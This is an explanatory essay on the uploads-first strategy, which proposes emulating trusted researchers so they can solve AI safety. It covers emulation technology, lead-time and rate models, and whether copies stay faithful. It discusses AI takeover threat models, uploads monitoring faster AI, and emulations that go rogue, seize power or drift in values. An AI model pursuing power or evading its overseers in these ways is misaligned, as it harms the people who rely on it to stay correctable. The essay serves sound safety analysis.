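# The uploads-first strategy and the loyalty of emulated safety researchers

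## What brain emulations are and where the proposal came from

The uploads-first strategy is a proposal for making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe by copying trusted people into software before anyone builds a powerful AI by other means. The copies would run fast and in large numbers, and would work out how to build such an AI without disaster. The idea took shape around 2010 among a few researchers who feared what AI might do and thought it might be possible to copy a human brain.

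Whole brain emulation is software that models a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. A person who exists in this form is an upload, also called an "emulation" or "em". De novo AI is advanced AI that people design or train from scratch, without copying a brain.

### Scanning, interpreting and simulating a brain

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), a technical roadmap that grew out of a two-day workshop at Oxford University in May 2007. The roadmap defines the task as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that, when run on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original.

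They define a simulation as something that reproduces a system's outward behavior, and an emulation as something that also reproduces the internal chain of causes. Suppose a system has state x(t), receives input I, and follows the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), with output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system with its own rule F simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance, when started from nearly the same state. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

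A brain emulation probably cannot meet the strict version, because the brain's dynamics are likely to be chaotic, and two chaotic systems that start almost alike will drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, in which the model's error is smaller than the brain's own noise and the emulation does only what the original might have done. An emulation of a trusted researcher would therefore be a second person who says things she might say, but it would not predict what she will say on a given day.

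The method requires engineers to understand little about how the brain works. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compared it to porting a program, which someone who knows the language can move to a new machine without knowing how the program works. Sandberg and Bostrom mostly agree, but add that researchers need some understanding of brain function to know which data matter and to test the result.

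The first step is scanning, which would probably destroy the brain. Technicians would preserve the brain chemically or by freezing it, cut it into thin sections and image each one. The workshop's consensus was that this requires a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across. Magnetic resonance imaging of a living brain cannot do better than about 7.7 micrometres, more than a thousand times coarser than 5 nanometres, because water moving in the tissue blurs the image. A project that depends on choosing the right people would therefore have to choose from people who had already died or were willing to have their brains destroyed.

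Software must then correct distortions in the images, trace each cell, find the synapses (the junctions between cells) and estimate how strongly each one acts. In 2008, it was still an open question whether images of structure could reveal that much about function. Biologists had mapped the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, by 1986, but two decades later they still lacked detailed measurements of how the cells behave electrically.

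The last step is to run the model, along with a simulated body and surroundings. The computation this takes depends on how much detail the model needs. Most workshop participants expected the necessary level of detail to fall within the range below. The estimates are Sandberg and Bostrom's, for one human brain running at ordinary speed.

| What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year processing costs $1 million |
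|---|---|---|---|
| Firing neurons and their connections | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 to 2042 |
| Also voltages and currents in parts of each cell | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 to 2068 |
| Also concentrations of chemicals | 1,000,000 | 10²⁵ | 2044 to 2087 |

The earlier year in each row assumes that computing costs fall at the pace of supercomputers, and the later year assumes the slower pace of ordinary computers. Sandberg and Bostrom called their figures debatable, and concluded roughly that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if the level of detail in the middle row is sufficient. On the slower trend, emulation by then would require a billion-dollar project, which moves the date from 2068 to 2049. The dates cover only hardware. Sandberg and Bostrom found scanning and interpretation much harder to forecast, because few people worked on them and no mass market was driving their development.

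Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that there is a level of detail between the atom and the whole brain below which the particulars don't matter. They called this scale separation, and accepted that whole brain emulation would be infeasible without it. Computers have such a level, since one can emulate a chip's logic without modelling the currents in it, but turbulent fluids do not. There was some reason to worry that brains might not either, since experimenters had shown that stimulating individual neurons can influence an animal's decisions about what it senses.

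They also defined grades of success. At a modest grade, the emulation shows generic brain activity, such as sleep and waking. An "individual brain emulation" resembles the activity of the original brain more than that of any other, and keeps most of its memories and skills. A "social role-fit emulation" can do a normal human job, and at the limit, people who know the original cannot tell the two apart. The uploads-first strategy needs at least these last two grades, and arguably something stricter, because a copy could resemble its original more than it resembles anyone else and keep most of the memories, yet lose some of the patience or conscience for which the project picked that person.

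Consciousness and personal identity are at the top of the scale, and the roadmap leaves them aside. The safety case can mostly do the same, because it depends on what uploads do. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, argues that a copy with the same causal organisation as a conscious brain would be conscious, but is unsure whether it would be the same person. Those questions affect whether it is ethical to make, use and delete such copies, and who would volunteer.

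An emulation differs from a system that learns to act like someone. A learned imitation, such as a language model trained on one person's letters and conversations, is fitted to behaviour, and its internal machinery can be anything that reproduces that behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom considered whether a recording of everything a person sees and does would be enough to produce an emulation. They rejected the idea because a brain has at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths, spread over 10²² possible connections, while a lifetime's recording comes to less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. By a rough calculation that is not theirs, specifying which 10¹⁴ of the 10²² possible connections exist would alone take about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits if the wiring has no pattern to exploit, some fourteen times the size of the recording.

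So records of behaviour do not uniquely determine a brain. The count does not settle whether they determine the behaviour that matters. The difference between an emulation and an imitation still affects how far each can be trusted. If emulation works, a copy's behaviour in an untested situation comes from the same mechanism as the person's own. An imitation matches the person in the situations its data covered, but its mechanism may produce different behaviour elsewhere.

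### Copies, speed and saved states

The strategy relies on things that can be done with software but not with a body, beginning with copying. The first emulation of a person is expensive, but after that anyone with the file and enough hardware can start another. The two are identical at the moment of copying and diverge as they have different experiences. Hanson pointed out that copies, unlike children, need no upbringing or training, so a skilled workforce could grow as fast as factories turned out computers. A project could run a thousand copies of one excellent researcher. Easy copying also puts the emulated person at risk. Hanson imagined an upload who loses a single copy to pirates and ends up with millions of illicit copies in forced labour.

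An upload's speed depends on its hardware. An upload running a hundred times faster than a human experiences a hundred years of subjective time in one calendar year. The outside world seems sluggish to it, and messages from far away seem slow to arrive. Hanson calculated that a body 7 millimetres tall could keep pace with an upload thinking about 260 times faster than a human.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected early emulations to run at close to ordinary human speed. In the trends they used, processing power per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years. At that rate, an upload running a hundred times faster would cost the same about 7 to 13 years later. This assumes that speed depends only on processing power, but communication between processors is also a bottleneck. Hanson wondered whether uploads might go mad, or lose the ability to learn, after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective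 years. At a hundredfold speed, a few hundred subjective years would pass in a few calendar years.

A saved state is a stored snapshot of an emulation from which identical copies can start. A project could save a researcher when she is rested and at her best, then start from that state each morning, but the restarted copy would remember nothing the previous one learned. The project could also start copies from the same state in many different situations and compare what they do. In her 2011 talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon described saving a copy at a moment of peak productivity and rebooting once it began to feel differently. She added that "Big Brother" could use this method to hold a person's goals in a particular arrangement.

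### The AI problem as it looked in the 2000s

Anna Salamon worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which aimed to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from I. J. Good's 1965 proposal that machines smart enough to make themselves smarter would find further improvements and soon leave human intelligence far behind. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) had already placed machine intelligence among the technologies that might decide whether humanity has a future. Yudkowsky (2006) opened a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* by warning that people would conclude too early that they understood AI.

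These authors worried mostly about AI that programmers would design and whose goals the programmers would have to get right. In her talk, Salamon reasoned that an intelligence with goals rearranges the world to suit them, more deeply the smarter it is, and that most changes on that scale would kill everyone. Possible values also vary far more widely than those found among animals, so designing a powerful AI that leaves human arrangements intact requires great precision. Competition makes the problem worse, because developers in an arms race have a reason to give up safety for speed.

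Emulation seemed to avoid the first difficulty, because a decent person can be copied without anyone writing down what that person values. But Salamon gave four reasons why AI could bring change quickly: copying, faster hardware, easy coordination among copies of one mind, and self-improvement. At least the first three also apply to uploads. A project that can run many fast copies of trustworthy people can do the same with anyone else, or with a copy of a trustworthy person that went wrong.

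### From Hanson's essay to the Singularity Institute

The idea of moving a mind into a machine is much older than the uploads-first strategy. Sandberg and Bostrom trace it from J. D. Bernal, who speculated in 1929 about replacing the brain piece by piece, through decades of science fiction. They credit Ralph Merkle with the first careful technical analysis, a report from 1989.

Hanson published his essay in 1994 in *Extropy*, a magazine for transhumanists, who hope to overcome human biological limits through technology. He had spent nine years in AI research and thought designing intelligence from scratch might prove so hard that uploads would come first. In his acknowledgements, he mentions earlier discussions of related issues, many on the Extropians mailing list, with Merkle among the participants.

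He was making an economic forecast. If even a few uploads were willing to copy themselves for low pay, he argued, wages would fall and the population would grow rapidly. Selection would then favour whoever accepted the hardest terms. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out capable candidates with "the most extreme and pliable values", which are not qualities one would want in the guardians of a dangerous technology. He expected some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly. To prevent revolt, he recommended integrating uploads into ordinary society and warned against treating them as property.

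Like the later supporters of uploads-first, Hanson wanted uploading to come sooner, but his reason was that computers would keep improving while people waited, so a delayed transition would be more sudden and more unequal. His argument did not involve making de novo AI safe. In his account, the upload era ends when such AI becomes cheap enough or when people learn to redesign minds.

Writers in the 2000s connected the two subjects, and some of them saw dangers in uploads. In one scenario in Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, people upload and copy themselves many times, and it later becomes possible to connect individual mental modules from different minds. Salamon cited the essay for the danger that competition would remove human values and keep only job skills.

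At an Oxford seminar on 27 January 2010, Carl Shulman, an independent scholar supported by the Singularity Institute, presented *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman, 2010). He argued that evolutionary selection would favour groups of related programs whose members sacrifice themselves for the group, and that such groups could threaten human values but also help solve problems of global coordination. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, the abstract for her 2011 talk, Salamon recalled that a large majority had already favoured the safety case for emulation in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop.

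Salamon gave that talk on Thursday 4 August 2011, according to AGI-11's *Schedule* (2011), at a workshop held alongside a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. The talk was joint work with Shulman, and the organisers had planned for talks of about ten minutes (AGI-11, *Workshops/Demos*, 2011). By September 2011 the conference's website linked to a video of the workshop session. In January 2014 MIRI (2014), as the Singularity Institute was by then called, released a video of the talk with its slides and a transcript.

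A year after the talk, Shulman wrote in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* (2012) that it would be reassuring if the first widely deployed emulations were stable, loyal and humane. The strategy could work only if the copy keeps the values and judgement for which the project chose the original, stays loyal over what may be centuries of subjective time, resists taking power when its speed and numbers make that possible, and arrives in time. The hardware, brain imaging and neuroscience needed for emulation would also, as Salamon acknowledged, speed up AI that borrows from the brain without copying anyone.

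## The argument for building emulations first

Salamon compared a world with emulations to one without, and expected neither to last. A world with emulations would change quickly, because emulated researchers could design de novo AI faster than human ones. She thought the world without emulations could end in human extinction, totalitarianism, or an intelligence explosion (the runaway self-improvement that Good had described), which people might or might not control. She therefore asked whether going through a period of emulation first would improve the odds of a good outcome, and thought it probably would.

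So the strategy doesn't need emulations to be safe. It needs them to be safer than whatever would otherwise come, a point also found in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of how brain science might help. One can set the argument out as six premises and a conclusion:

1. On the present course, someone will build powerful de novo AI before anyone knows how to make it safe.
2. It is possible to emulate chosen people before that happens.
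3. The emulations will behave enough like their originals that what we know about people applies to them.
4. Emulation will speed up safety research more than it speeds up the work that leads to disaster.
5. With the extra research, the emulations will find a way to make AI safe, or will establish that nobody should build it yet.
6. They will keep working for this purpose even when their speed and numbers would let them do something else.

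Conclusion: a good outcome is more likely if emulations come first.

The case for funding emulation research also assumes that the money would speed up emulation more than it would speed up brain-like AI. Salamon was least certain whether anyone could make emulation come first, and concluded only that the idea was worth investigating.

### Choosing people and designing institutions in advance

In the abstract for her talk, Salamon pointed out that a project could use what psychologists already know about people. It could select candidates carefully and use mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how rules can lead people to serve a common purpose by following their own interests. For example, a project might pay emulations for each error they find in a colleague's safety proof, so that nobody gains by letting a weak proof through. Designers could test such rules on ordinary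 employees years before the first upload. They can't test rules for a de novo AI that early, because nobody knows what it will want until someone has at least designed it.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* takes a similar reason from a 2014 work by Bostrom. People have long experience of each other, so they could anticipate an emulation's behaviour much as they anticipate a colleague's. A participant in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023), an online dialogue about a plan to upload people before 2040, said that human minds usually go wrong in recognisably human ways.

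Emulation may also make it harder for developers to neglect safety. A company in a race can have a de novo AI that works well long before it has one that is safe. An emulation gets both its skills and its motives from the same scanned brain, so if it works well, its motives should also be fairly close to the original's. The essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* disagrees, arguing that researchers are much more likely to end up with something capable but only partly human, because a copy could lack the brain features that make a person decent and still have enough of the others to be useful.

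*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), a paper on whom to upload first, recommends candidates of a suitable age with no brain injury or mental disorder. It also suggests uploading a team of AI safety researchers at the same time, to reduce the danger if any one emulation goes rogue.

However, a project can choose only among people who volunteer. One commenter on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* expected anyone who volunteered for destructive uploading to be deeply atypical, and perhaps a dangerous fanatic. Others replied that people volunteer for space flight and try to climb mountains that have killed dozens of climbers, and that a patient with weeks to live has little to lose. The commenter still thought the pool would be uncomfortably narrow, because volunteers would also have to be good at the research. Psychology may also be a poor guide to someone who has been awake for 300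 years, because everything psychologists know comes from people who have one body, think at one speed and die within about a century.

### Monitoring later AI, and relying on theory

An AI that runs much faster than its overseers can do a lot between inspections. If it does a human year's worth of thinking every day, an overseer who checks its work each morning has a year of it to read. An upload running 365 times faster than a human could follow the AI's work as it happened, and a thousand copies could divide up the reading. This is why Salamon expected uploads to find it easier to monitor later, less humanlike generations of AI. The advantage is smaller if the AI's reasoning is hard to understand at any speed, because a fast overseer has more time to study it but may still miss something important.

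Faster uploads would also have less computing power for each year of thought. If an upload ran a thousand times faster than a human researcher, the same computers would perform only a thousandth as many operations in each year it experienced. This is why Salamon expected uploads to prefer theory. They would have more reason to work out on paper what a human laboratory might find by "brute force". Designers who understand why a system works also have a better chance of predicting what it will do in new conditions.

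In her talk, Salamon described this as working with "subjectively slower computers". She mentioned Yudkowsky's joke about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", in which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Uploads would speed up along with the computers, so for them the threshold would stop falling.

Computing would keep getting cheaper for everyone else. A rival with human staff and fast computers could still use brute force, and uploads would have no substitute for it if theory wasn't enough. Preferring theory because it takes less computing doesn't make it more likely to work. If safety questions can only be settled by large experiments, fast uploads would spend much of their subjective time waiting for results.

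### Turning a four-year lead into 4,000 years

Salamon illustrated the value of speed with an arms race. The United States had the atomic bomb about four years before any other country. If one player had the same lead in emulation, and enough hardware to run uploads a thousand times faster than people think, the uploads would have 4,000 subjective years (the lead multiplied by the speed) to design more careful safety measures. She also mentioned hundredfold speeds and leads of only some months. Only the 4,000 in the table below is her figure, and the others come from the same multiplication.

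| Lead in calendar time | At 10 times human speed | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 25 years | 250 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| 4 years | 40 years | 400 years | 4,000 years |

Researchers emulated at a hundred times human speed would have 400 years to work during a four-year lead, but only 25 years during a three-month lead.

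The hardware condition is demanding. If the first uploads run at ordinary speed, then on Sandberg and Bostrom's hardware trends it would take 11 to 19 years before uploads could run a thousand times faster at the same cost, and a four-year lead would have ended well before then. A rich project could pay for more processing instead of waiting. If the processing for one upload at ordinary speed costs $1 million, and speed depends only on processing, an upload running a thousand times faster would cost about $1 billion.

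Another commenter on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* did a similar calculation for the whole world, assuming all its computers together could perform about 10²² operations per second. That would be enough for fewer than 10,000 uploads at ordinary speed if a model of firing neurons is detailed enough, and for at most one if the model must also track electrical activity within each cell. Running ten uploads at a thousand times ordinary speed takes about as much processing as running 10,000 at ordinary speed. The world has more computers now, but an early project might still have to choose between a few fast researchers and many slow ones.

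Speeding up an emulated researcher can help more than copying it. A thousand copies working at ordinary speed for four years do 4,000 years of labour, as does one copy working a thousand times faster, but some steps in research can't begin until others are finished. For example, a hypothetical problem might take one researcher 100 years, with ten of those years spent on steps that must be done in order and the other 90 on work that can be divided freely. A thousand copies at ordinary speed would need ten years and about a month, too long for a four-year lead, while a single upload running a thousand times faster would finish in about five weeks. Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. Copies of one person would also tend to share that person's blind spots, so adding more of them may produce few new ideas.

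Speed has a similar limit. If ten of the 100 years are spent waiting for a factory to make chips or for a physical experiment to finish, the upload running a thousand times faster will still take a little over ten years. The 4,000 years are available only for work that uploads can do by thinking, or on computers fast enough to keep up with them.

Uploads also need to be able to learn. In the comments, davidad, whose plan the dialogue discusses, thought that uploads made by any known process probably couldn't form memories. Four thousand years would then consist of short episodes that each start from the same state. Such a project would depend on factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can solve a hard problem by splitting it into small, mostly independent pieces. Davidad was very unsure whether the hypothesis is true, and doubted that uploading would avert disaster even if the uploads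 could learn.

A lead can also shrink. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* applies similar reasoning to AI models that think 10 to 100 times faster than humans ("alignment" here means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend). In that account, a cautious coalition keeps its lead only while it leaks no technology and moves as fast as its competitors. A project that stops other work to concentrate on safety uses up its lead. And a project four years ahead in emulation may be much less than four years ahead of the first dangerous AI, since a rival could build a dangerous de novo AI without emulating anyone.

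### Whether dangerous AI would speed up too

Extra research time is worth much less if the people building dangerous AI get it too. Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov argued about this in an online discussion in 2012. Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory for AI because it seemed to help the builders of unsafe AI as much as anyone trying to make AI safe, and wanted to put off such work until emulation, or some other way of raising human intelligence, had arrived or was close. Nesov asked what emulation would change, since it would give more time to both safety researchers and other AI researchers, and the other researchers would still be more likely to finish first in any given period.

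Both thought it would matter who controlled the emulations. Nesov accepted that a safety project that dominated the technology could spend thousands of subjective years on the problem, compared with perhaps 50 to 80 years, and at most 150, before emulation. But Nesov saw no reason to think safety researchers were more likely to dominate the technology than to solve the problem without it.

Dai answered that safety researchers would have a fairer race if the goal were emulation. Making AI safe is much harder than making it powerful, so without emulation they would need far more talent and computing power than their competitors. Everyone building emulations would have the same task, so a small advantage might be enough. Dai also thought that the winners, even if they had no special interest in safety, would have no strong reason to rush into de novo AI. They would gain little that they did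 not already have, and they could take the time to think it over.

Nesov replied that people might rush anyway, out of "natural stupidity", and that this was a reason to develop safety theory early, so that the winners would take the case for delay seriously. Nesov recalled estimating the chance of never getting safe AI at about 95% with research before emulation and 97% without it.

A constant-rate model makes the disagreement exact. The model and its numbers are an illustration and do not come from Dai or Nesov. Suppose safety researchers succeed at a rate of a per year, disaster strikes at a rate of b per year, and whichever happens first settles the matter. The chance that neither has happened by time t is e^(−(a+b)t), and the chance of success in the next short interval dt is a·dt. Adding up over all times gives:

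P(safety first) = a / (a + b)

With a = 0.01 and b = 0.09, safety comes first 10% of the time, and the average wait is ten years. If emulation speeds up both kinds of work a hundredfold, the rates become 1 and 9. Safety still comes first 10% of the time, but the average wait falls to about five weeks. Nesov worried about this outcome. If only safety research speeds up, the chance that safety comes first is 1/1.09, or about 92%, which is what Dai hoped a cautious winner could achieve.

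Most realistic cases lie between these two. If safety work speeds up a hundredfold and dangerous work tenfold, safety comes first about 53% of the time. A temporary lead also helps, but less. If safety researchers have the hundredfold speed for three months before everyone else gets it, safety comes first about 30% of the time.

The model assumes that the rates stay constant, so that a problem researchers have studied for 50 years is no closer to a solution than one they took up yesterday. It assumes that safety work never speeds up dangerous work, although Dai had stopped working on decision theory because he feared it would. It also assumes that success and disaster are final and are the only possible outcomes, which leaves out an agreement to stop. More realistic assumptions would change the percentages, but probably not the general point that emulation helps to the extent that it changes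 the ratio of the two rates.

The ratio may move the wrong way. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a recent assessment, emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. If so, rivals with such AI could speed up dangerous research more than a team of uploads speeds up safety research. The assessment places most of the value of early investment in a scenario where a global moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature. In the model's terms, the moratorium keeps b low while a rises. Without something like it, the case for emulation depends heavily on who develops emulations first.

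### Whether a longer search would find the answer

Even if only the uploads get extra time, they might not solve alignment. In the comments on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, someone who was apparently Yudkowsky doubted that faster alignment researchers would be enough. Another commenter replied that ordinary researchers with a hundred years could probably solve the problem, if it has a solution. The first commenter guessed that after the century they would instead settle on an answer that sounded right but didn't work, and kill everyone by using it.

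Readers asked questions about the guess that its author did not answer in the thread. One asked whether it applied only to the current mix of alignment researchers, or also to the most careful tenth of them, or to a community of many copies of Yudkowsky. This matters because an uploads-first project can choose whom to upload and run as many copies of the best researchers as its computers allow. Another reader asked whether the author assumed that someone would build AI when the hundred years were up, using whichever solution sounded best.

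The same reader thought it strange that researchers could work for a hundred years without finding out that most of the approaches they produce would be fatal, if someone can already tell this today. Perhaps a few people can see the flaws but can't convince the rest, and a community under pressure settles on whatever most of its members accept. In that case, the outcome depends on how the project makes decisions as well as on how long its researchers think.

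Adding a third rate to the model shows why more time might not help. Let c be the rate at which the project adopts a false solution and builds a dangerous AI with it. The same researchers produce both true and false solutions, so speeding them up multiplies a and c equally. With a = 0.01 and b = c = 0.09, a hundredfold speed-up for the project alone gives a true solution first only about 10% of the time, compared with 92% when false solutions are impossible. Speeding the project up further barely changes the result. The project has to get better at telling true solutions from false ones, or be willing to stop when it can't tell.

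Salamon allowed that a period of emulation might end in a lasting halt to research instead of in de novo AI. But a project whose rivals are catching up must eventually act or persuade them to stop too. Another commenter on the uploading dialogue argued that we already have a safety strategy that would certainly work, which is for nobody to build very powerful AI, but that not everyone will follow it. The commenter asked why everyone would follow the uploads' advice instead.

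In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky says that a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that "actually work robustly in practice", would probably be enough to build safe AI, so he does not think it is impossible in principle. But the people who wrote that textbook would know from experience which ideas had worked. Uploads running at a hundred times human speed could do a hundred years of thinking in one calendar year, but would have only one year of contact with the outside world. They could run many experiments on small AI systems in that time if their computers were fast enough, but they might still not learn how a much more powerful system behaves without building one.

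*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that nobody can learn to align advanced AI without also learning new things about how to build it, and that such knowledge tends to leak to people who will use it carelessly. But a group that keeps its work secret has to work alone on a problem that is too hard for a small group. The essay applies this argument to human researchers, but it also applies to uploads. A thousand copies of ten people are a large workforce, but they have only ten people's training and habits of mind, and if they publish to get outside criticism, they help their rivals.

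It's hard to say who is right about the hundred years, because no research community has spent a century on a problem where a full-scale failure would leave no chance to try again. More time seems likely to help a project that can recognise its own mistakes, and the objection is strongest against a project that has to act at a fixed date.

### Uploads that enhance themselves

The commenter who doubted that faster researchers would be enough hoped instead that uploading would also allow "upgrading", which they expected to work, though not trivially. The person who disagreed about the hundred years saw less difference between the two plans, since fast researchers could work out how to upgrade themselves.

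Salamon compared the brain to spaghetti code, a program so tangled that it is hard to change one part at a time. But evolution improved brains by trying variations, and she described how a project might begin enhancing emulations the same way. It could try variations on copies, then spread any version that worked across all its hardware at once. The variations could be biological changes or experiments in education. Education seems gentler, since it wouldn't alter how neurons work. A project could teach a hundred copies of a mathematician in a hundred different ways and keep the method that produced the best researcher.

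Changing the brain itself is riskier. Most random changes would do harm, so a project that selected for intelligence would create many damaged copies before it produced a better one. The people who agreed to this would be those who weren't horrified by it, and they may not be the most cautious. Selection would also be slow in subjective time, because the only good test of research ability may be to let a copy do research for years. At a hundredfold speed, those years would pass in weeks of real time, but the slow subjective pace would give the unaltered uploads time to notice if a copy's values had changed.

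In the rate model, enhancement is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finding a true solution by more than it raises the chance of adopting a false one. Greater intelligence might help by making errors easier to spot, or it might produce false solutions that are harder to detect. Another commenter thought enhanced uploads could protect humanity without solving alignment, by staying smarter and faster than any hostile AI, provided they had similar access to digital resources. The uploads would then have to stay ahead indefinitely and remain on humanity's side as they changed.

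Salamon warned that once people start editing brains, the results can "become inhuman fast". *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes similar dangers. Uploads could accidentally damage their own values, or the power that comes with intelligence far beyond the human range could corrupt them. Even so, it argues that true uploads could probably improve themselves well with safeguards, and that the attempt may be worth the risk if unsafe AI would otherwise cause human extinction.

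A project that enhances its uploads faces a version of the problem it set out to solve, since it has to make a mind more intelligent without changing what it cares about. It has an advantage over the designers of an AI built from scratch, because the first mind is already human and each step can be small. But with each step, human psychology becomes a less reliable guide to what the upload will do.

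## What a copy keeps of the person

A project that never enhances its uploads could still end up with people it didn't choose, because copying itself can lose or distort something. The third premise of the argument was that emulations will behave enough like their originals for our knowledge of people to apply to them. It combines three claims:

- The copy behaves like the person now.
- The copy has the person's values.
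- The copy will develop as the person would.

Friends could check the first claim in an afternoon of conversation, but a copy that passed that test could still fail the others. To check the second, they would need to see what the copy does when it stands to lose something by being honest, and checking the third might take years.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses separate scales for how much of a personality a brain model reproduces, whether its behaviour remains accurate in situations its data doesn't cover, and whether it can learn over seconds, days or years. It also distinguishes whether a model is an emulation from how accurate it is, since a model can have the right kinds of parts and still match the brain badly.

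### A faithful copy

In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom imagined an emulation accurate enough to keep all of a person's beliefs, desires and personality. If it also keeps the mechanisms of learning, all three claims hold. The emulation would also have the original's faults, and it would develop as that person would if they lived as software, which nobody has done.

Even a perfect copy can want something different from its original, because some desires refer to whoever has them. If a researcher wants to be the person who solves the alignment problem, each copy will want to be that person, and the copies will be rivals. They will all want the same thing if the researcher only wants somebody to solve it. So a project would have to consider whether its candidates' desires refer to themselves, as well as whether the candidates are decent.

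The strategy would also need a way to tell whether a copy is faithful. A participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* asked whether emulations would be human-like or only "humanish", meaning that they behave like people but work differently. The participant expected researchers to find out by checking whether a copy's responses have the same causes as they would in a living brain. The participant also guessed that the simplest way for an emulation to fake enough human traits is to actually have them.

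That check requires recordings from individual cells, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect such recordings to cover only a small part of large brains for the foreseeable future. Brown, a researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research, says scientists don't agree on what a "good enough" copy would be.

### A copy that cannot form lasting memories

The emulation that davidad (David Dalrymple) had in mind might resemble the patient H.M., who could hold a conversation after brain surgery but could not form new lasting memories. The plan would copy only what fast thinking needs. People react quickly, davidad reasoned, so their neurons must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can diffuse only across the tiny gap at a synapse. Everything else must be electrical, and voltages exist only across membranes. The copy therefore needs only the synapses and membranes, including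 the many kinds of protein that control how membranes behave.

In the comments, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen objected that most of the thinking we care about takes more than five minutes and may depend on changes to the synapses. Another commenter pointed out that the roundworm *C. elegans* stores some of what it learns inside its neurons. When it resets its preferred temperature, for example, the cells must make new proteins, which takes hours. A model of the worm's electrical activity could predict each movement correctly and still leave out this kind of learning.

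Steven Byrnes agreed with Benson-Tilsen. People can do a lot without changing their synapses, such as answering questions about an upside-down purple tree they have just imagined. Byrnes thought that GPT-4, a leading language model in 2023, could do that kind of thing about as well, but that it couldn't work something out over days or weeks.

The dialogue's organiser imagined uploading a gold medallist just before the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that GPT-4 could not do. The copy's synapses could not change, but the organiser guessed that it would do about as well as the student. Byrnes had no firm view, but said that much of the working out had happened during months of practice before the exam. A copy of the physicist Edward Witten that couldn't learn would know far more string theory than GPT-4, but Byrnes thought it could not write groundbreaking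 papers as Witten does.

The olympiad takes hours and rewards skills the student already has, while the string theory paper requires someone to build on ideas they did not have a month earlier. Safety research looks more like writing the paper, unless a project can divide it into pieces small enough for a copy to finish before it forgets what it has learned.

Written notes would help only up to a point. Suppose, generously, that a copy can keep a day's reading in mind, and that each eight-hour session adds notes that take ten minutes to read. After 48 sessions, the next copy would spend its whole day reading. The project would have to shorten the notes, and whoever did so would choose what the researcher knows.

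A copy that starts each day afresh satisfies the first claim for a while and does not develop at all. It is safer in one way, because it can't gradually come to care about something else. But people also rely on memory to act on their values, as when they keep a promise or notice that a colleague's story has changed from one month to the next. A copy without that memory might be as honest as its original but easier to deceive.

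### A crude copy, and gaps filled by machine learning

Bostrom thought that a cruder kind of emulation would probably come before an accurate one, and that it would produce a "distorted human-ish mind". The distortion may not be obvious, because engineers who don't know how some part of the brain works can train a model to stand in for it, and the result may look very good.

Researchers building an emulation will have gaps to fill. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the same recordings of brain activity often fit more than one set of model settings, and that nobody can yet reliably infer how neurons behave from their structure. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Lisa Thiergart, a researcher at MIRI, suggested that AI might fill the gaps between sparse tissue samples. Researchers would then test whether they could tell the reconstructed activity from activity recorded in living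 tissue.

A simple model shows what such a test can miss. Split the brain's state into fast electrical activity a and slowly changing properties w, such as the strengths of synapses. With input I, each short step gives:

a(t+1) = F(a(t), w(t), I)

w(t+1) = w(t) + εG(a(t), w(t))

F is the rule for activity, and G is the rule for learning. A short recording reveals a lot about F. But because ε is small, w hardly changes during it, so many versions of G fit the data about equally well. Over a long period, G determines what the person becomes.

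A copy could match the person for seconds or minutes and still become someone else over weeks. As an invented example, suppose the person's own learning rule strengthens a certain synapse by 0.001% of its starting strength per waking minute, while the copy's trained rule leaves it unchanged. After a ten-minute recording, the two synapses would differ by 0.01%, which would be very hard to detect. After four weeks with 16 waking hours a day, they would differ by about 27%. An upload running a hundred times faster than a human would reach that point in less than seven hours.

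The danger is greater if engineers adjust the missing parts until the copy does its job well. They would then be selecting for competence, and probably many learning rules make a mind competent but only a few make it learn as this person did. Each improvement could make the copy more useful but less like the researcher the project trusted. A participant in the dialogue worried that endless adjustment would make bad models fit very well, which would hide their flaws.

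Some ways of filling gaps are worse than others. The rule by which synapses change may be much the same in everyone. If so, a project could learn it from other people's tissue and take only the synapses' strengths from the scan. davidad suggested measuring proteins in samples from every brain area and learning how they relate to the shapes of cells, to avoid measuring them throughout the brain. Researchers could test that relationship on samples they had held back. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend learning how structure determines function in small animals, where researchers can measure almost everything, and then applying the results to larger brains.

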